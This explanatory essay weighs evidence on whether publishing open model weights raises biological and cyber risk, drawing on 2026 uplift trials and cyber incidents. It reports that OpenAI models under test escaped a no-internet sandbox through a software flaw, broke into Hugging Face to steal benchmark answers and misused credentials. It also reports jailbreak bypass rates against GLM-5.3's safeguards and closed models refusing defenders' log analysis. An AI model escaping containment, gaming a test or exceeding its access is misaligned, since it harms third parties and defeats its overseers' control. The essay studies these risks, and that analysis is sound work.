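The model made no material difference to the biological plans, but it did to the radiological ones, which involve spreading radioactive material. A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for existing plans that participants revised. This standard is demanding, so the study could have missed a smaller improvement that still mattered.

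Amazon responded to the radiological result by adding safety training and updating its content filter, and the model then no longer exceeded the threshold. Neither measure would work well in an open-weight model, so a developer planning to release weights would learn more from testing the model without these measures.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with twelve other open models on biology questions and computer-based tasks. The company rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model did not materially add to the threat from comparable open models. However, the tests measured what the models could do alone, not how much they helped people.

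Uplift may also differ between kinds of attacker, so it is risky to generalise from novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that organised groups can use a model's information better than lone attackers because they can pool skills and equipment. Well-funded states may gain less in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter more when a state already has specialists and advanced laboratories. The review also warns against directly comparing written tests with laboratory trials. A novice may answer questions about a technique correctly and still be unable to carry it out.

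### Biology in the laboratory

The largest published test of laboratory work took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best available language models. They had eight weeks to complete tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

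Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters and experts in their survey how many participants in each group would complete all three. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, and virologists were furthest off.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
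| Median forecast of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages represent five people out of 76 who succeeded and four out of 77. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is poor evidence that the models made no difference.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. People with models also got further through most of the procedures. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

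Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. This fits the common view that the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people get from doing or watching laboratory work. A written answer may not teach someone what healthy cells look like.

Bad advice was also part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA task, the original analysis recorded that 56 people in the group with models had asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

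However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The others might have succeeded less often even with the right advice, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, choosing the pieces required no manual skill, and the models should have been able to help with it.

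Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A new trial might therefore find more uplift. But the forecasters expected only a small change when Parry and colleagues asked them again after the trial. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with models would succeed if Active Site, which ran the trial, repeated it in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

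Hong and colleagues used closed models with their safety filters turned off, so the trial is a reasonable guide to what equally capable open models could do. But the best open models of late 2026 are probably more capable than the ones the participants used.

Scientists also disagree about how much laboratory skill an attacker would need. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic techniques, so relying on people's inexperience is a poor security strategy. They base this on their own and their colleagues' laboratory experience rather than on a trial.

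The trial also left out obstacles that an attacker would face. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and the participants never had to join the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker could spend longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help, which the participants could not do.

### When a remaining obstacle limits the harm

The total biological risk stays low while laboratory work is difficult to master and materials are difficult to obtain. People often argue that a model therefore cannot add much risk, but these obstacles do not necessarily reduce the factor by which a model increases the risk.

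Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of making a workable plan, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of success. A model that raises the chance of a workable plan to 80%, without changing the other two, raises the overall chance to 0.4%. A successful attack is still very unlikely, but four times as likely as before.

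An attacker using biology has to succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In the propaganda campaign, by contrast, the costs of writing and distribution added up, and making one of them free achieved little.

The difficulty of laboratory work does reduce the factor by which a model raises the risk if the steps depend on each other. If only trained biologists can do the laboratory work, and they could already make a workable plan, then a model that helps everyone else plan adds almost nothing. The effect of release therefore depends on how many people have the laboratory skills but lack the knowledge a model would give them. Trials with complete novices cannot measure this effect, and researchers have done little laboratory testing with people who have some training.

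Specialised biological models could also help someone cause harm. They can design proteins and predict a pathogen's properties, and developers have already published many of them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. These tools would remain available even if a language model were kept closed, though a good language model could make them easier for beginners to use.

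A better trial would compare people using only the internet, people using a closed model with its normal safeguards, and people using an open model with its safeguards removed. Only the difference between the last two groups measures the effect of publishing weights, and none of the trials above compared them. If a large trial with current models found no difference between those groups, even among people with some laboratory training, that would count strongly against the prediction that open weights increase biological risk. If novices with open models did much better at the whole procedure, the need for laboratory skill would no longer seem like much of a barrier.

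### What private use hides

The lack of known attacks by people using open models is weaker evidence of safety than it might appear. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found and blocked five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). If the scientists had used a downloaded model, its developer would have had nothing to examine.

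A lack of misuse reports is more reassuring when misuse would be likely to be reported. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone is misusing a model in a particular way. If a closed service would detect and report this 80% of the time, a lack of reports lowers the estimated chance of misuse to about 17%. If misuse of an open model would be reported 10% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 47%.

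Some harms are easier to see than others. Sexual images often reach the victim or the police, while propaganda works best when nobody recognises it, and a failed attempt to grow a virus may leave no public trace. Image abuse may therefore look more common, relative to the other two, than it is. Reports of AI-related incidents have increased since 2021, but this may be partly because journalists pay more attention to them, and embarrassed fraud victims often report nothing.

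Private use hides benefits as well as harms, although harms tend to produce complaints. A hospital that summarises records on its own computers has no reason to tell the model's developer, and a patient whose doctor saves an hour may never know that AI was involved.

Observers can badly misjudge the balance of harm and benefit if they see a different share of each. Suppose an open model does 1,000 units of good and 50 of harm, but observers see 1% of the good and 20% of the harm. They will count 10 units of each. If the percentages were reversed, they would count 200 units of good and 0.5 of harm, and the model would look far safer than it is.

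Surveys can help because researchers don't have to wait for reports. The ten-country survey of intimate images found victims whose cases might never have reached a court or a newspaper. Researchers could also ask hospitals and small businesses what they do with open models and what they would use instead. Surveys work less well for rare events, and people who misuse a model are unlikely to answer honestly.

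## Cyber-capable open models in 2026

Cyberattacks test the theory better than biology does, because people can study real attacks instead of harmless substitutes. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of using open models to find software flaws to be low, because the models added little to the tools attackers already had and defenders could use AI too. By the summer of 2026, open models could find serious flaws and turn some of them into working attacks, called exploits. Whether the risk was still low therefore depended much more on what defenders did.

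Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. In July, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at helping develop exploits.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines. The agents then collected credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The agents reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

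Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it when it published this account on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack came from its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. To measure their maximum capability, it had reduced their refusals and left out the filters it uses for customers.

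The test gave the models no direct internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages, used it to reach the internet, and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then stole the answers from its database. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. The company shut down the prototype, which it had never planned to release.

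Open weights played no part in this attack. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the prototype, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that its normal guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. But anyone can run an open-weight model without such guardrails. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in August that the incident gave a glimpse of what typical attackers would be able to do within months.

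The security specialist Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison (2026) quoted the day after OpenAI's announcement, believed that an open model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way and attacked most networks if someone had built it the right security-testing software. This is an expert's opinion, not an experimental result, but if it is right, keeping newer models closed protects people less than it seems to, because the older weights are already on the internet.

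### Why the victim used an open model

The defence did depend on open weights. Hugging Face's automated monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out suspicious signals, detected the intrusion. The company then had to reconstruct the agents' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face first sent the log, which was full of real attack commands, to leading closed models through their APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attackers' data nor the credentials in it left the company.

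How much open weights helped here depends on what they are compared with. If the closed services had accepted the log, Hugging Face could probably have finished about as quickly, though it would have had to send the credentials to an outside company. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders more help. With that access beforehand, Hugging Face might not have needed an open model.

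A programme like this can cover only the organisations its developer chooses, and the developer has to approve them before an attack begins. Hugging Face advised other defenders to test a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Hugging Face could have tried DeepSeek V4-Pro instead of GLM-5.2, since AISI counted it among the leading open models for cyber skills. Publishing GLM-5.2 may therefore have added little benefit in this case, even though Hugging Face gained a lot from having some capable open model.

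*When guardrails go wrong*, an essay published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, treated the incident as a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. That holds for organisations with security experts and enough computing power. One reader of Hugging Face's account asked what smaller victims could do, and whether a model with 27 billion parameters would be good enough. Another replied that GLM-5.2 itself could run on four small desktop machines. Even then, many small businesses would have nobody with the security knowledge to use it.

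### Two weeks of delay

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Until then, only selected security partners could use it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model in controlled environments to find such flaws.

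Z.ai published a comparison with Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without cyber safeguards that only approved organisations can use. The Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen reported the results:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
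| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Four more hours let it complete 25 more tasks, compared with 66 more for Mythos 5. Its weaker exploitation might favour defenders, who can often repair a flaw without building an attack, while attackers need one that works. This advantage is limited because, as Baptista and Chen point out, defensive researchers also routinely turn flaws into working attacks.

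Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a two-week head start gives defenders about a 9% chance of putting protections in place in time, compared with about 70% for a one-year head start. Many businesses install updates slowly, so a flaw that Z.ai's partners found on the first day could still have been unpatched in many places when the weights came out.

But defenders had been preparing for longer than that. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

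GLM-5.3's weights appeared almost five months after that announcement. In the same example, a five-month head start gives a 54% chance of success. The lag between closed and open models therefore gave defenders much more time than Z.ai's delay did. Both helped only people with access to a strong model and users of software those people had repaired.

Z.ai published the weights at the end of August under the permissive MIT licence. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have no plan to lift that requirement on a fixed date.

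### What the testers found

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published an assessment on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete exploits on its own.

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview may differ little in their ability to build exploits. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both models failed most of the time, but a failed attempt matters little to an attacker who can try again.

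Later tests found that GLM-5.3 was much better than earlier open models but still behind the best closed ones. Irregular, an AI security company, gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which could make it risky for defenders to use on a live network. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

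Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In simulations, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious people. They added that the model's abilities could also help defenders secure their systems.

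These bypass rates measure Z.ai's safety work more than the effect of publishing the weights. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed with the same safeguards, attackers could have used the same simple techniques on its hosted service. Z.ai could then have prevented some of the harm by improving the safeguards and closing abusive accounts, so publication would be responsible for only part of it.

Better safeguards would not have solved the problem either, because people who run a model themselves can get around them. CAISI made this point about GLM-5.2, even though the model seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models.

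The weak safeguards also made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face. If it had refused to read attack commands as reliably as the closed models did, the company would have had to alter it first or find another model. The same weakness would have helped an attacker in the same way, as the amplification argument predicts.

### Lambert's prediction and his second thoughts

On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert argued that the danger had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview seem so alarming, but he saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. Attacks would have increased, he thought, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

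Lambert said that people who warned about open weights were in effect predicting that current open models would cause harm on an unprecedented scale by crippling computer infrastructure, and that this prediction could be proved wrong. Blanco, summarising the post, also noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by that date.

Five or six weeks is a short time in which to look for such evidence. Criminals need time to build a new model into their tools, and victims may take months to notice or report an intrusion. Even then, investigators usually cannot tell which model the attacker ran privately. The lack of known attacks counted against predictions of immediate disaster, but it was weak evidence about what would happen over the following year.

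Later that month, companies disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. People began to call it "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by the earlier post but was nervous about it.

He regretted not having defined "fine". He now expected an expensive period in which the software industry would have to change how it works. He thought he should have given more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted this kind of instability, but he still believed people would muddle through.

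Lambert also looked for the predictions of disaster he had been arguing against. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, which Lambert considered a more reasonable prediction.

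Statements such as "could be severe" are hard to test because they give no threshold for damage and no timeframe. Wiblin's claim is more definite, but it concerned a release in April, before Project Glasswing's defenders had done most of their work. If the world coped with GLM-5.3 in September, this may be partly because those defenders had already found thousands of flaws, so it doesn't show that an open-weight Mythos would have been harmless in April.

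### What a wave of disclosures means

A vulnerability disclosure reports a flaw, usually so that people can fix it, so a rise in disclosures can be a sign that defence is working. Lambert suggested that more people and resources had gone into trying to "patch the internet". He also cited a report that cyber incident responders were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working.

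But disclosure can also help attackers, who may exploit a flaw before everyone has installed the patch. If AI doubles the number of critical patches in a month and a hospital's technical staff can install only as many as before, even well-meant disclosures make the hospital less safe.

The disclosures also provide little evidence about the effect of open weights, because an announcement can describe a flaw without identifying the tool used to find it. Researchers may have found some flaws with closed models such as Mythos Preview, and others with open models or no AI.

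Lambert describes how researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to create a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, even if they didn't click on anything. The experiment showed that people outside the big AI companies could use an open model to build a serious attack on well-defended software.

Lambert also saw it as an example of how many things have to go right for an attacker. After finding the flaw, an attacker would still have to put the website online and get people to visit it.

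Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, gives a reason these other steps may not offer much protection. Most criminal hacking has no single bottleneck, so a private AI agent that helps with many tasks could change it greatly. Saxe imagines criminals managing teams of agents that break into networks, maintain their access and spread to other machines with only occasional supervision. Agents could also help set up websites and write the messages that attract victims. Saxe thought GLM-5.2 was already capable enough to start this change, in which case the most important release was in June, not August.

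### Attacks in the autumn

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to hosted ones. The result was faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack. The Centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

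This is the best evidence so far that open models have contributed to real attacks, but it does not show how much they contributed. The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but other open models had also appeared during the summer, closed models had improved, and criminals had had more time to learn to use agents. The timing alone is not enough to tell how much each of these contributed to the rise.

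| Event | Which models were involved | What is known about the effect of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's closed models | No part in the attack; GLM-5.2 helped the investigation |
| Epoch AI's Firefox exploit | GLM-5.3 | Enabled outsiders to build a working attack in research |
| Disclosures in October | Often unknown | May have helped find some of the flaws |
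| Rise in attacks since September | Open models and resold access to hosted ones | Contributed, but nobody has published a reliable share |

The British findings fit Lambert's expectation of an acceleration better than they fit predictions of sudden disaster. They also count against his early impression that little had changed. An increase in ordinary attacks can do a great deal of damage even if no single attack is remarkable, since thousands of small organisations may each lose a few days' work or their customers' data.

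Good security practice would have stopped most of the attacks, so defenders have an effective remedy, unlike the victims of faked intimate images. But the many organisations that have neglected basic security are now the most exposed to cheap automated attacks, and they cannot all improve at once.

### If only closed models had existed

How much open weights added depends on what the same attackers would have done without them. Some were already using closed models. Saxe cites two Anthropic reports of criminals and spies using Claude to carry out much of an attack. Resold access lets people use closed models without revealing their identity to the developer.

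Suppose that criminals carry out 100 attacks a month with open models. If open models did not exist and criminals could still carry out 70 of those attacks with resold access to closed models, open weights would be responsible for 30 additional attacks. If they could carry out only 20, open weights would be responsible for 80. These figures are invented, but in both cases, counting every attack that used an open model would overstate the harm from open weights, and the same is probably true of real attacks.

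Many attackers probably could not switch easily from open models to closed ones, because their developers can shut down suspicious accounts, which makes resold access more expensive and less reliable. But the best closed models are more capable, so an attacker who gets past their safeguards may do more damage with each attempt.

The calculation also has to subtract attacks that open models prevented. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face quickly find out what the intruders had taken and which credentials to replace, though it did not keep them out. Researchers who use open models to find software flaws may prevent attacks if the software's makers fix those flaws in time. Nobody has counted prevented attacks, which are harder to notice than successful ones.

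Withholding only Z.ai's GLM-5.3, however, would have delayed attackers by two or three months at most, and by less if Kimi K3 was good enough for their purposes. They could still have used K3 in the autumn and, from November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a strong closed model in AISI's tests. Defenders without access to closed models would have lost the same two or three months.

Investigators who seize a server or recover attackers' software could make these estimates much better by recording which model the attackers used. Tracking attacks after developers of closed models crack down on resold accounts would also help. If attackers switched to open models and carried out as many attacks as before, access to closed models would have been adding little harm beyond what open models already allow, and open weights would be undermining the crackdown. If attacks fell sharply, open models would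 be a poorer substitute than many people fear.

The 2024 judgement that open models posed little marginal cyber risk was reasonable when the models could barely help with serious attacks, but it needs revising. GLM-5.3 can build some exploits about as often as a closed model that Anthropic considered too risky to offer to the public, and attackers are using open models. Defenders can use AI too, as Kapoor and colleagues expected, but finding flaws faster protects only the systems where someone installs the fixes.

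### Who gains from each account

Most of the organisations that described these events had money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if customers and governments come to see open Chinese models as dangerous. Its tests also made Claude's safeguards look good. The exact bypass rates depend on Anthropic, but the evidence for GLM-5.3's abilities does not, because CAISI, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute all reached similar conclusions about them.

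OpenAI also competes with open models, although it has published some of its own. Its president's warning about attackers came weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into another company. OpenAI used its account of the incident to invite defenders to apply for its trusted access programme, which may well help them but also brings them to its products. The account also includes some embarrassing details, such as how the models escaped from the test.

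Lawfare cites an unnamed source, whom Axios described as close to the Trump administration, as saying that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. *when guardrails go wrong* also accuses closed developers of lobbying to hold back their competitors. Not everyone at these companies takes the position that suits their employer. Some people dismiss Chinese models as products of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), but Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain how well Kimi K3 performed.

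Hugging Face depends on people sharing and using open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved the company's long-held belief that openness and broad access make AI safer. But the attack came from models that were not open. The company's detailed account supports a narrower conclusion, that defenders need a model that will not refuse them in an emergency. Nvidia, which agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, sells chips to developers of both open and closed models. It gains when more companies run models on their own hardware, as Hugging Face did during the attack.

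Z.ai benefits when people adopt its models, because some of them will pay for its hosted service. Announcing that GLM-5.3 was too capable to release immediately was both a sensible precaution and good publicity, as was Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. A longer delay would have given defenders more time, but also given Moonshot and other competitors a chance to publish first.
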